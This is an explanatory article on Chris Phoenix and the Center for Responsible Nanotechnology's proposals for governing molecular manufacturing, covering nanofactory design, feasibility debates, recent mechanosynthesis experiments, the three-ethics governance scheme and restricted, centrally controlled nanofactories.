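# Chris Phoenix's proposals for governing molecular manufacturing

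## What molecular manufacturing is and why Phoenix thought it needed governing

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things in which computer-controlled machines assemble molecules piece by piece, placing nearly every atom of the product where the designer wants it. The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Many writers now call it atomically precise manufacturing. It has little to do with most of what is called nanotechnology, such as carbon nanotubes and very fine powders. Nobody has built a machine that does it, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could.

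Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002 to prepare for molecular manufacturing. Phoenix was director of research and Treder was executive director. They told Cascio (2006), in the interview *Revolution in a Box*, that CRN was a volunteer think tank with no paid posts, though by then they had gathered a task force of more than 60 outside experts. In *Accurately Describing a Technology That Does Not Yet Exist*, Treder (2004) described the mission as educating the people who would influence the technology or be affected by it. Phoenix's proposals all concern a hypothetical machine called the nanofactory, and they range from sharing the work among three kinds of organisation to building factories that refuse unapproved designs.

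### Inside a nanofactory

A nanofactory builds its products with fabricators, devices a few hundred nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) that bond molecules together under mechanical control. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) pointed out that a single fabricator working at a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. A gram of carbon, for example, holds about 5 × 10²² atoms and would take 1.6 billion years. So the factory has to run a vast number of fabricators at once and then join up what they make.

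Molecular manufacturing starts with a cheap, simple chemical feedstock. In an earlier essay, *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) imagined a two-pound tabletop factory that ran on methanol. Each fabricator is fixed in place, takes in feedstock molecules and builds one "nanoblock", a cube about 200 nanometres wide, roughly the size of the fabricator itself. A nanoblock has room for a simple computer processor or a set of tiny motors. In a process called convergent assembly, small robotic machinery then joins eight blocks into one block twice as wide, somewhat larger machinery joins eight of those, and so on. Every few hours, Phoenix's metre-wide factory would make eight blocks about 5 centimetres across and join them into a product that could unfold into something bigger than the factory.

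Going from 200 nanometres to 5 centimetres takes about eighteen doublings of width. Since each fabricator makes one block per cycle, the factory would need more than 10¹⁷ fabricators. Phoenix thought this was manageable because the layout repeats so strictly that anyone who can control one fabricator can control them all by repeating the same kinds of instruction. Later designs dropped the nested stages. John Burch and Drexler proposed a flat sheet of fabricators that lays down the product one layer at a time, and Phoenix took up that version too.

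The 2003 design does not include a fabricator. Phoenix assumed one, and openly acknowledged that no complete design, or even a complete set of parameters, existed. His result is therefore conditional on somebody building a working fabricator. If that happens, a full-size factory could follow quite soon, because the rest is mostly ordinary engineering. CRN took this as a reason to hurry. In the announcement, Treder's *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Phoenix argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing might prove easier and faster to develop than many people thought. That may be so, but his result assumes that all the chemistry works, and most of the doubt is about the chemistry.

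### A billion in a month

Most of Phoenix's worries start with the fact that a nanofactory's products would include more nanofactories. Suppose a factory can make one copy of itself per day, and each copy does the same. After *n* days there are 2ⁿ factories, which is 1,024 after ten days, about a million after twenty, and just over a billion after thirty. This is the "billion factories in a month" that Phoenix described in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes taken by the charity evaluator GiveWell while it was looking into global catastrophic risks.

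He added the condition that the feedstock must be available. This matters because a billion two-pound factories weigh nearly a million tonnes, and half of that mass appears on the last day. Limits on raw material, power and cooling would presumably slow the copying well before then. But the argument holds without the last ten doublings, because a million factories in under three weeks is already an industrial base. CRN also had faster copying in mind. Phoenix and Treder told Cascio that one factory could become thousands within a day, which implies that each factory would copy itself about every two hours.

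Design would speed up as well. A team that can build a prototype in hours, at almost no cost, can try designs and discard them freely. The founders compared this with computer chips. Engineers can reprogram one kind in seconds, whereas a custom-made chip takes a team several months, mostly spent checking for mistakes.

### Why weapons came before grey goo

Phoenix never ranked grey goo as the greatest danger of molecular manufacturing, though it was in the popular imagination. The term means free-living machines that copy themselves by eating the natural environment. In 2002 he argued that such a device would be very hard to design and that no company or army would want one, since specialised machines that do not copy themselves would do any given job better. Nor would anyone make one by accident, because a fabricator bolted into a factory and fed on methanol could not leave and live off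 the natural environment. By 2014 he had listed what a builder would have to add: a miniature mobile factory, a mobile processor for raw material, a small efficient computer for each machine and a system for harvesting what it needs, all in a package too small to clean up easily. Treder (2005), in *Nanobots Not Needed*, made the related point that modern plans for molecular manufacturing no longer included runaway nanobots.

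Phoenix still expected that somebody would eventually try to make grey goo, since people write computer viruses for fun, but he thought other things would go wrong first.

The most important of these was war. A nation that had nanofactories while its rivals did not could invent new weapons quickly and make them in enormous numbers. Phoenix's examples in 2014 included mosquito-like machines that deliver poison. The rivals would see this coming, so they might race to catch up, or attack before the leader was ready. The leader might wreck a rival's technical base, or force intrusive surveillance on it, to keep it from catching up. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can roughly calculate what the other could do. Phoenix doubted that anyone could make that calculation when the weapons kept changing, and he thought attack would be much easier than defence.

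The strength of this argument depends on how long a lead lasts. If factories double in number every day, a country three weeks behind has about one two-millionth as many as the leader. That lead looks decisive, but the leader's growth must level off once it runs short of material or energy, and the follower then closes the gap just as fast. A short lead is dangerous mainly if the leader is willing to use it at once, and fear that it will makes a pre-emptive strike tempting. The military argument therefore depends on both fast copying and mutual suspicion, but not on anyone wanting a war.

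Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists a fast arms race ending in global war, economic and social disruption, oppressive government, environmental damage and other risks. The economic worry was that cheap local production could wipe out jobs in manufacturing, transport and mining. If the factories spread widely, criminals could build sophisticated weapons, and policing them could restrict civil liberties considerably. CRN also counted failure to use the technology as a danger, because patents, secrecy or needless safety rules might keep life-saving products from people who could have had them for almost nothing.

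Some people who have considered the same list are less worried than Phoenix. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) weighed the effects sector by sector and leaned towards a net benefit, largely because cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might nearly solve climate change. They counted possible help with nuclear disarmament as a military benefit and violence by rogue actors as a military harm. They did not quantify the effects, and their only firm conclusion was that research on the technology should go along with efforts to govern it. Phoenix himself told GiveWell that the threats might never materialise, since people have not pursued many dangerous uses of biotechnology, and petrol would have sounded terrifying before it came into use.

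### The case against giving it up

When CRN began, some people were proposing relinquishment, which means giving up research on a technology because it is too dangerous. Phoenix gave two reasons against it in 2002. The first was that it would fail because someone would develop molecular manufacturing anyway. China, Europe and Japan all had thriving nanotechnology programmes, and progress in biotechnology, micromachines and scanning-probe microscopes was making the work easier every year. The second was that the benefits were too great to give up: environmental repair, clean and cheap manufacturing, medical breakthroughs, powerful computers and easier access to space.

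CRN took a position between relinquishment and what it called resignation, which meant giving up on managing the technology at all. Its founders wanted development to go as fast as it safely could because, they argued, "the only realistic alternative to responsible development is irresponsible development."

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because those national programmes funded nanotechnology broadly and hardly any of the money went to molecular manufacturing. In 2014 Phoenix estimated that molecular manufacturing received about $1 million a year worldwide, excluding any secret projects. He also said that scientists who worked on it had faced career limitations since the mid-1990s, partly because leaders in the wider field feared that talk of its risks would cost them funding. So for two decades something like relinquishment happened without a law. This does not show that a ban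 would hold. People neglected the technology because they doubted it would work, and a convincing demonstration would quickly remove that doubt. But the neglect does suggest that "someone will build it anyway" was a claim about what would happen after such a demonstration, and there had been none by 2002.

### Can anyone build it?

The most famous argument over feasibility was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed their exchange in December 2003, and Baum (2003) introduced it in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The exchange settled very little, but a more useful dispute followed a year later, after Phoenix invited Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham whose research involves moving single molecules, to explain his objections in detail.

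Moriarty replied with an eight-page letter, in which he mainly criticized Robert Freitas's scheme for making the first tool. Freitas, a colleague of Drexler's ally Ralph Merkle, proposed taking a molecule that can deposit carbon and growing a diamond crystal around it to serve as a handle. Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow in the required shape. Phoenix answered that Freitas had a second method, which was to lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and let the two bond. Moriarty pointed out that, by Freitas's own account, this method gave poor control over the tool's position and orientation, a problem for a machine meant to work with atomic precision.

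The physicist Richard Jones described the general disagreement in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, on his blog Soft Machines. Drexler's supporters thought the main task was to show that the technology could work in theory. They regarded getting there as an engineering problem, in which a reaction that failed could be replaced with another. Experimenters thought that details such as which reactions work determine whether something takes ten years, takes fifty or never happens, and that every discarded option narrows the range of what the final machine could make. Moriarty's objection was narrower. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he credited Drexler with choosing his system carefully in *Nanosystems*, but could not see why anyone thought the method would extend to practically all other materials. He also thought Smalley had misunderstood key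 parts of the idea.

Two national science academies considered whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The Royal Society, Britain's academy, was dismissive in its 2004 report. It found nothing in refereed journals to suggest that such machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or industry wanted to develop them. The US National Academy of Sciences was more cautious in 2006. Its committee, which had asked CRN for a presentation in February 2005 (Phoenix 2005, *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*), identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But it declined to rely on them because the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments.

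In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reassessed both verdicts. Its staff gave the Royal Society's limited weight because the relevant discussion filled only two pages, relied on a few sources, and seemed to address Drexler's older picture of tiny roving assemblers rather than factories. They read the American committee's verdict as inconclusive. Most of the people they interviewed found some form of the technology plausible in principle, and Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. The review was brief, and the staff did not try to judge the technical arguments themselves. Ribosomes offer some encouragement because they already build proteins to exact molecular instructions, but they work in water and are very different from a factory that builds with diamond.

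### What laboratories can do in 2026

Researchers have now begun to carry out the experiments that the American committee asked for. Most of this work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Its scientists include Freitas and Merkle.

A scanning tunnelling microscope maps a surface by passing a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. It can also push atoms around, but the operator seldom knows how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which is the difficulty Moriarty had pressed. To deal with this, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the setup in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They put a flat silicon crystal where the tip would be and scattered tall, three-legged molecules on the surface facing it. Each molecule acts as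 a tip of known structure and as a chemical tool. In 27 of 28 trials, they pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the silicon by mechanical motion alone, without applying a voltage.

Adding atoms came next. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reported placing two-carbon units at chosen spots on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The researchers drew an X from nine units (18 carbon atoms) and stacked new units on old ones to make four-carbon chains, a small step towards building upwards. The success rate was 93% for a first unit and between 84% and 97% for the later steps. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) described work on bare silicon, where the same tool deposited carbon only about half the time and often tore out a silicon atom instead.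 The team then redesigned the tool by shortening its legs and replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to take out about ten atoms in sequence.

With these advances, "try another reaction" looks like a better answer than it did in 2004. Moriarty's own group has moved in the same direction. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, describe building a compact cluster of three copper atoms by lowering them from a conventional tip, which they call first steps towards assembly in three dimensions. In their experience, few tips reliably release single atoms one after another.

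Other researchers have stopped trying to handle atoms one at a time. Most of the designs proposed at a 2023 workshop, described in Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023), let molecules assemble themselves into blocks a few nanometres wide and then put the blocks in position. Larger blocks tolerate more jitter, so assembly could take place in liquid at room temperature.

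Both routes still have an enormous distance to cover. One of Phoenix's 200-nanometre blocks, if it were solid diamond, would hold about 1.4 billion atoms, against 18 in the Ottawa X. At a 93% success rate per step, a hundred steps would all succeed less than once in a thousand tries, so a fabricator would need far better reactions or a dependable way of fixing mistakes. The Ottawa team also uses up a new tool molecule for every unit of carbon it places, and a full-size microscope still does all the moving. Japanese researchers bonded single silicon atoms into place in the 1990s and after, but CRN's founders said this was not a large-scale manufacturing technique because it relied on a full-size microscope. The same is true of everything done since.

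## Three Systems of Action: dividing the work between three kinds of organisation, to 2003

Phoenix's first plan for governing molecular manufacturing would have divided the work between three kinds of organisation: those that protect, those that trade and those that share. Each kind would follow its own rules of conduct. He took the idea from Jane Jacobs's book *Systems of Survival* (1992).

### Jacobs's two systems

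Jacobs held that people make a living either by taking or by trading, as Taggart (2014) notes in *The only 3 ways of making a living*. Each way has its own code. The Guardian code suits armies, police forces and governments, which defend land and laws. Their members value loyalty above money, follow tradition, and may have to use force or deceive an enemy. The Commercial code suits merchants, who do well by being honest, thrifty and inventive, and never use force.

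Phoenix (2002), in *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications*, called these codes "ethics", meaning the rules that an institution places on its members. Ethics should change with the setting, whereas morals, a person's own beliefs about right and wrong, should not. For example, a soldier who offers secrets to a rival army is probably committing treason, while a company that offers secrets to a competitor may just be opening talks about a licence.

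Jacobs warned against mixing the codes, and called the results "monstrous moral hybrids". Her example was a police department that tried to become more efficient, a Commercial virtue, by paying officers a bonus for each arrest. The officers responded by making many false arrests. Phoenix also cited the Mafia, which both trades and uses force, and the Soviet economy, in which a government ran commerce by command.

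### A third system

Neither code fits people who give their work away. Pat Gratton noticed this in about October 2000, after a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler had co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology. In *Ethical systems*, a post on the institute's discussion site Nanodot, Gratton sorted the people at the meeting by Jacobs's codes and found almost no Guardians. Some were traders, who wanted legal protection for inventions and hoped to make a lot of money. Others wanted information to be free and looked forward to an economy without scarcity. Gratton called them Idealists because they put dedication to an ideal first. Gratton warned that a community without Guardians would tend to overlook whatever a Guardian would worry about.

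Tom McKendree then compared the three codes in a table, *Comparison of Idealist, Commercial and Guardian Syndromes*, and guessed at the missing entries. Phoenix built on this table, renaming the Idealists "Librarians", and by November 2002 he was calling their code the Information system. His version is narrower than Gratton's, in which some Idealists could be devoted to privacy and others to openness. A rule such as "publish all information" hardly suits those devoted to privacy. The Information system in effect describes open-source programmers, who let anyone copy and change their software.

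These rules come from the longer table that Phoenix published in December 2002:

| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Rely on force | Shun force | Shun force |
| Trade | Shun trading | Rely on trading | Shun trading |
| Truth | Deceive for the sake of the task | Be honest | Publish all information |
| Authority | Respect hierarchy | Adapt to the system | Shun authority |
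| Change | Adhere to tradition | Be open to inventiveness and novelty | Invent and create |
| Property | Defend your territory | Respect contracts | Respect authorship; ignore ownership |
| Comfort | Make rich use of leisure | Promote comfort and convenience | Ignore comfort |

Phoenix matched each code to a kind of interaction. Guardians deal with zero-sum situations such as car theft, where the thief gains what the owner loses. Commerce is positive-sum, because a farmer with too much wheat and a neighbour with too many eggs both gain by swapping. He called copying information unlimited-sum. His example was Peter Samson, an early programmer who wrote software that let a primitive computer play music. Samson gave the software to the computer's manufacturer to pass on to any owner who wanted it. Each new user gained, and Samson lost nothing and got the credit.

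"Unlimited" is a little strong, because the total gain stops growing once everyone who wants a copy has one. Suppose that *N* people each get a benefit *b* from a copy that costs *c* to make, and that the original design cost *F*. The total gain is *N*(*b* − *c*) − *F*. When *c* is close to zero, each new user adds almost the full benefit. But somebody still has to cover *F*, with money or unpaid work, and this matters a good deal for the proposal.

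Phoenix defended even the unpleasant Guardian rules. He expected that a nanotechnology police force would sometimes need to act quickly and invasively against people who had done nothing wrong, so it had to be incorruptible. "Shun trading" and "be exclusive" help prevent bribery. "Adhere to tradition" discourages the force from rushing into solutions that do more harm than the original problem. None of these rules does much to stop officers from abusing their power for reasons other than money, which is at least as serious a worry in such a force.

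### From one organisation to several

Phoenix began applying the codes to nanotechnology in February 2001. In *Can we have "some" regulation of nanotech?*, he assumed that governments care about their citizens, that corporations care about their shareholders and possible customers, and that idealists often care about nobody in particular. He also assumed that most organisations try to grow past the point where growth does people any good. On these assumptions, no one kind of organisation should have the whole job.

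Phoenix's readers on Nanodot doubted that anyone could regulate molecular manufacturing. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech regulation* summarises the discussion. One reader objected that a single person could give the whole world access to the technology. Another, Robert Bradbury, argued that inspectors could not verify a device without taking it completely apart. Phoenix replied that even short-lived regulation would allow time to prepare defences, education and surveillance.

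He followed this with a design he had worked out with Robert Chappell. The post, *Administering Nanotechnology*, on the Foresight Institute's Nanodot, is undated, but its place among neighbouring items on the site dates it to late February or March 2001. Phoenix proposed one "interlateral organization" with a branch for each code. Each branch would work out its own answer to a policy question, which he hoped would be fairly easy because its members thought alike. The branches would then bargain with one another, each understanding the others' points of view. Moralists and scientists would advise all three but would not make the decisions.

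The Guardian branch would need representatives from every major industrial nation, and the Commercial branch might look like a large consortium. Together, the branches would inspect military programmes, certify products and their designers, and settle moral disputes, such as whether to release programs for making mind-altering drugs or birth control. Phoenix thought the three constituencies (citizens, customers and people who use free things) would cover much of the world's population. He compared the arrangement to the checks and balances of the US government.

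By December 2002 Phoenix no longer favoured a single organisation. He argued that no person or organisation could follow all three codes at once, and that an organisation switching between them would leave even its own members unsure what to expect. Dividing one organisation into separate branches would still be difficult, because leading a Guardian organisation is so different from leading a Commercial or Information one. He concluded that the work needed several organisations with clear lines of responsibility.

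He also explained what would go wrong if one of the three were missing. Without Guardians, companies' fear of lawsuits might keep products safe for a while, until somebody found a flaw and turned a product into a weapon. Without Information groups, pirates at home and abroad would circulate designs anyway. And if Guardians restricted commerce too tightly, a black market would form. This is a good case for involving all three kinds of people, but a weaker one for putting them in separate organisations. His only reason against making them branches of one organisation was that the branches would be difficult to lead, and governments already run armies, universities and postal services together.

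Treder took the scheme to an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany, in the autumn of 2003. The announcement by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), gave the paper's title as "Three Systems of Ethics", but by March 2004 Treder was citing it as "Three Systems of Action". He also classed CRN as an Information organisation, so the people planning the Guardians' share of the work still came from outside the Guardian group, much as Gratton had feared.

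The Darmstadt paper added a history that Phoenix's 2002 papers lack. In the extracts quoted by *Kolme systeemiä* (2005), a Finnish blog post, Phoenix and Treder described taking as the original system, used by plants, animals and human hunter-gatherers. Trading arrived with agriculture, and sharing became possible in the information age, when copying cost little or nothing. The last step is doubtful, because hunter-gatherers shared food long before computers existed, and Phoenix himself had traced the Information code partly to the older habits of academic research. Taggart, who also extended Jacobs's two ways of making a living to three, associated his third with dealings between friends. The narrower claim that computers made it cheap to share with millions of strangers is enough for Phoenix's purpose.

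### The Internet as a model

In December 2002, Phoenix proposed that the separate organisations work together on a shared network of nanofactories, modelled on the Internet. A government agency had created the Internet, companies and paying customers had helped to fund its growth, and hobbyists had written software for it. Any group could use the Internet without first agreeing with the others on its purpose.

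Under Phoenix's proposal, nanofactories would stand in people's homes or, if they proved too expensive, in local service bureaus. Guardians would regulate what the factories could make, companies would charge tolls and royalties, and information groups would improve the factories and give away designs. To build a product, a user would send its blueprint to a factory. Phoenix estimated that the methanol needed to make a whole new factory would cost less than a dollar. He wanted products made from free designs to carry no added charge, partly because he feared that people would otherwise turn to illegal factories.

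The comparison partly supports Phoenix's case, because the Internet did bring soldiers, shopkeepers and hobbyists onto the same equipment without a single body having to run everything. But he gave the hobbyists too much credit when he named them as creators of the Internet Protocol, the basic rules for moving data between networks. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed it with money from the US Department of Defense, a Guardian organisation, and the volunteers mostly built on that work.

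A bigger difference from the Internet is the harm a bad file could do. Phoenix had already explained in his February 2001 essay that nanotechnology would bring hacking and computer viruses into the physical world, where they could kill. The Internet mostly carried whatever people put on it, and governments worked out the rules later. That approach would be dangerous here, so the Guardians would have to be in place when the network opened.

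### A free medical device

For example, a volunteer might design a skin patch that monitors blood sugar and publish the blueprint under her own name, for anyone to use or alter. She earns only a reputation and the knowledge that she has helped people, which is the reward she wants under the Information code.

Her patch then needs approval. Phoenix expected even the simplest medical products to require careful study, and he cited the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Underwriters Laboratories, a private organisation that tests products for safety, as existing bodies that do such work. Once the patch is approved, any factory may build it for little more than the price of the raw material. A company can still make money by running the local factory or selling a nicer patch. Phoenix thought free products would tend to work well but be awkward to use, like the free operating system Linux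 next to Microsoft Windows. Customers would pay for comfort, style and a familiar brand.

The first problem is the cost of the safety study. Suppose the study costs $10 million, each patch costs $1 to make, and each user gets $50 of benefit. By the formula above, the public benefit exceeds the total cost once about 204,000 people use the patch, and with a million users the net gain is $39 million. But the volunteer receives none of this gain, and if a company paid for the study, its rivals could copy it the next day. Phoenix held that Commercial organisations must fund large parts of the technology's development. A government could also pay, since "dispense largesse" is one of the Guardian rules, but Phoenix did not settle who would pay for testing a product that nobody sells.

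Speed is another problem. In his 2001 comparison of the three groups, Phoenix gave the Librarians a planning horizon of months and the Guardians one of decades. Open-source programmers improve their work by releasing new versions often. If every change to the patch needs a new study, the approved version will soon be out of date, and some users will want to build the newer one without waiting.

### Must mixed organisations fail?

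Jacobs and Phoenix supported the warning about hybrids with a list of disasters. The list shows that mixing the codes can go badly, but they would also have had to look for mixtures that worked to show that it must. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, does a Guardian's job by deciding which products are safe, and it charges the manufacturers. Phoenix recommended it as a model in the same paper that warned against hybrids. The FDA is another awkward case, because an American law of October 2002 allowed it to charge companies for reviewing their medical devices.

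These bodies differ from the police department in Jacobs's example. The police officers got their bonus only if they made an arrest, whereas a testing laboratory charges its fee whether the product passes or fails. The danger remains, because the laboratory may still want to keep its customers happy. But the narrower lesson, that people who make judgements should not be paid according to what they decide, explains the false arrests just as well as Jacobs's broader one, without ruling out every organisation that combines protection with making money.

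Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur in satellite communications, deliberately proposed a hybrid. Rothblatt's "IntelRep" would be a treaty-based organisation in which every country could own a stake, with laboratories on different continents competing to advance the technology. It would aim to make a profit, because Rothblatt thought that risk managers with no prospect of reward turn into bureaucrats. The member countries would keep it in check. Intelsat, a treaty organisation that sold satellite links for decades before it became a private company in 2001, was a precedent. However, IntelRep would also help inspect nanotechnology around the world. Jacobs's warning seems right here, because an inspector with its own profitable laboratory has a reason to find fault with a rival's.

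Phoenix made a prediction that tested the theory. In December 2002 he wrote that companies that tried to make money from free information had been "doomed from the start", because users left as soon as anyone charged them. The successful ones, such as Amazon, sold ordinary goods and used the Internet to reach customers. Within a few years, however, Google and then Facebook had become enormous by giving users free services and charging advertisers. A defender of Jacobs could reply that these companies gather personal information on a scale that many people find monstrous, but they did not fail.

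Open-source software has changed in a similar way. Phoenix described Linux's thousands of contributors as unpaid, and his typical contributor added a feature to someone else's program at two in the morning. Today companies such as Intel and Red Hat employ the programmers who write most of the Linux kernel, the core of the system. They draw a salary under the Commercial code and publish their work under the Information code. Phoenix partly anticipated this. He praised Red Hat for selling support for free software, and noted that open-source licences rely on copyright law, and therefore on the Guardians' courts. He took this as proof that the three systems could cooperate, but it is also evidence that one organisation can follow two codes.

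The example of the paid programmers suggests a partial answer to the problem of the $10 million study. Companies pay for shared software when they need it as a component of something they sell. They might also pay to test a standard motor or sensor that went into hundreds of their products. The blood-sugar patch is a finished product that competes with theirs, so its designer would probably still need money from a government or a charity.

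### Who decides, and who obeys

When Phoenix gave up the interlateral organisation, he also gave up its procedure for settling disputes. In November 2002 he expected the different kinds of organisation to keep one another in check and solutions to "emerge from their interaction". A month later he wrote that an organisation that overreaches eventually fails, but can take a very long time to do so, as the Soviet Union did. He thought nanotechnology would develop too quickly for such corrections.

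Jacobs's scheme places courts, the obvious choice for settling disputes, in the Guardian system because they defend the law. Everyone else who can enforce a decision belongs there too. If a regulator bans the patch and its designers object, the judge therefore comes from the same system as the regulator. Democracies handle this by making judges independent of the police and the ministries, but Phoenix's three-way split does not provide for such a division within the Guardian system. The international administration that CRN called for in 2003 would at least have given the parties somewhere to take a dispute.

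Phoenix saw another difficulty in his own table, which lists "shun authority" as an Information rule. The people designing free products might refuse to submit them for approval, or grow frustrated and build illegal factories. He replied that scientists also prize their independence but have accepted regulation for decades. Anyone experimenting on human subjects must first send the plan to an institutional review board, a committee that checks whether it is ethical, and researchers who modify bacteria face similar restrictions. He added that designing a nanotechnology product would take a lot of training, and teachers could use that time to build a culture of responsibility.

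The reply works best for people with careers to protect. In the United States, researchers must consult a review board mainly when they use federal research money or work on products that need FDA approval. A university scientist who ignores the board can lose a grant or a job, but a hobbyist designing at home risks neither. Training might make most hobbyists careful, but Phoenix also expected a few people to build dangerous devices for fun, and the check on them would have to be in the factory.

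## The restricted nanofactory, 2003 to 2006

In January 2003, a month after they founded CRN, Phoenix and Treder published a plan for building that check into the factory itself, which they revised in December. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed a home nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven that would make only approved products. Its owner could use it to make more nanofactories, because every copy would have the same restrictions.

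### Strict about factories, relaxed about products

Earlier policy papers had put the options on one scale, from a complete ban to no limits. Phoenix and Treder had in mind *Forward to the Future*, a 2002 study by University of Tennessee law professor Glenn Reynolds. On a single scale, more safety always means fewer benefits, so they suggested two scales, one for controlling the ability to manufacture and one for controlling the products.

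They reasoned that a molecular manufacturing machine can copy itself and make products, but that most of those products cannot manufacture anything. A car made by a nanofactory could not turn into grey goo any more than a steel car could. A government could therefore regulate factories very strictly and most of their products fairly loosely, with tougher rules for weapons, devices small enough to spy on people unnoticed, and anything that contained a fabricator.

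Part of this idea was more than ten years old. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit divided nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Special-purpose machines called "limited assemblers" would make the approved products cheaply for everyone. Researchers could build whatever they liked inside tiny sealed laboratories, as long as only information came out.

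Unlike the limited assemblers of 1991, however, Phoenix and Treder's nanofactory could copy itself. This made their plan much cheaper to spread around the world, but an undiscovered flaw would spread with every copy. The two scales are also not fully separate, because the factory enforces the rules on products, so anyone who defeats its controls escapes both sets of rules.

### From fixed fabricators to a remote off switch

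The most basic control is mechanical, since fabricators fastened inside a factory cannot work on their own. Phoenix and Drexler developed this point in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper in *Nanotechnology*. They argued that manufacturing capacity could grow exponentially without anyone building grey goo, because a nanofactory's parts don't need grey goo's abilities or the small inherited changes by which living things evolve. They wanted a ban on building anything that resembled a dangerous self-copying machine, though they considered new weapons the bigger problem.

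This answers the fear of accidents well, but it doesn't stop a customer from ordering a weapon. Treder said in 2003 that people using the factories might run amok, even though the factories themselves can't.

Fixed fabricators make such customers easier to control, because every instruction has to pass through one interface. The simplest restriction would be to give the factory a built-in list of safe designs and no way to load more. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, since nobody could add a product invented after the factory was made. It also had a security weakness, because an owner could take the factory apart in private and look for a way to reprogram the list.

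They preferred a permanent link to a central controller. The factory would ask permission before each job and report its condition. If someone started to take it apart, it could raise the alarm immediately, and they expected the police to arrest that person. A factory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself.

That last rule conflicts with one of the benefits they hoped for, quick and cheap emergency aid. An earthquake that cut the network would also destroy every nanofactory in the area, just when people needed them. The designers could delay the destruction by a few days, but that would give a thief the same extra time.

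The factory also has to check that a design comes from the central library, which it can do with digital signatures. The library uses a secret number, its private key, to calculate a signature for each design. Each factory holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If anyone changes even one digit of the design, the signature no longer matches and the factory will not build it. The signature proves only where the design came from and that nobody has altered it, so the design's safety still depends on whoever approved it.

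Each design could carry conditions as well. A factory might make a medical tool only when a doctor asked for it, or a commercial product only after the user had paid. Governments could forbid a product within their own borders, and a physical network connection would show where each factory was. If someone found a security flaw in one model of factory, the controller could remotely switch off every factory of that model.

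### Designing with billion-atom blocks

Phoenix and Treder wanted people to be able to invent things despite these controls. They proposed that most designers work with ready-made blocks 1,000 atoms on a side, or a billion atoms each. A diamond block of this size would be about 0.18 micrometres wide, several times smaller than a bacterium. A designer could combine blocks into almost anything without knowing how the factory made them.

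The authors thought a designer could not use such blocks to make a new fabricator. The blocks would be too big to handle individual molecules as molecular manufacturing requires, or to take part in the chemistry of living things. The authors argued that no combination of blocks would be a nanofactory as long as no block contained machinery for assembling molecules.

Three examples show how approval would work. In one, a child designs a walking toy robot with a simplified program that offers only safe blocks. Software then checks the robot's stored energy, power, mechanical soundness and computing power. If the design passes, it needs no human review. It goes into a global catalogue with a signature and any local restrictions, and other people's factories can make it.

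A surgical tool would take longer. Its designer would need an engineering certificate, which the authors were willing to give any responsible adult because even a malicious engineer could not get round the factory's programming. During development only the inventor could make the tool. It would then need a safety and effectiveness study like those regulators already require. Any patent owner would set the licence terms, and the finished design might be available only at a doctor's request.

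Controls on a device that manipulates molecules, such as a machine that makes medicines, would begin before its design was finished. Phoenix and Treder feared that the designer could use the same abilities to make an illicit factory, so officials would consider each new ability separately before adding it to a suitably restricted design program. Phoenix and Treder expected such cases to be rare.

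The approval process evaluates each product separately and can miss dangers that arise from quantity, because the authors said that people could make as many copies of an approved product as they wanted. A toy with a small camera is harmless, but ten thousand of them could form the kind of surveillance network that the same paper listed as a risk. The controller could limit quantities, since every request goes through it, but someone would have to set the limit for each product.

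The claim about block size is also weaker than it seems, because a machine made of large parts can still work on single atoms. A scanning tunnelling microscope like the Ottawa team's does this through fine control of position. A designer with only billion-atom blocks might build thousands of good microscopes, get tool molecules like the Ottawa team's from an ordinary chemist and start developing a fabricator. This would still be a long and difficult project, but block size alone would not prevent it. The approval software would have to recognise a precise positioning machine whatever its designer called it.

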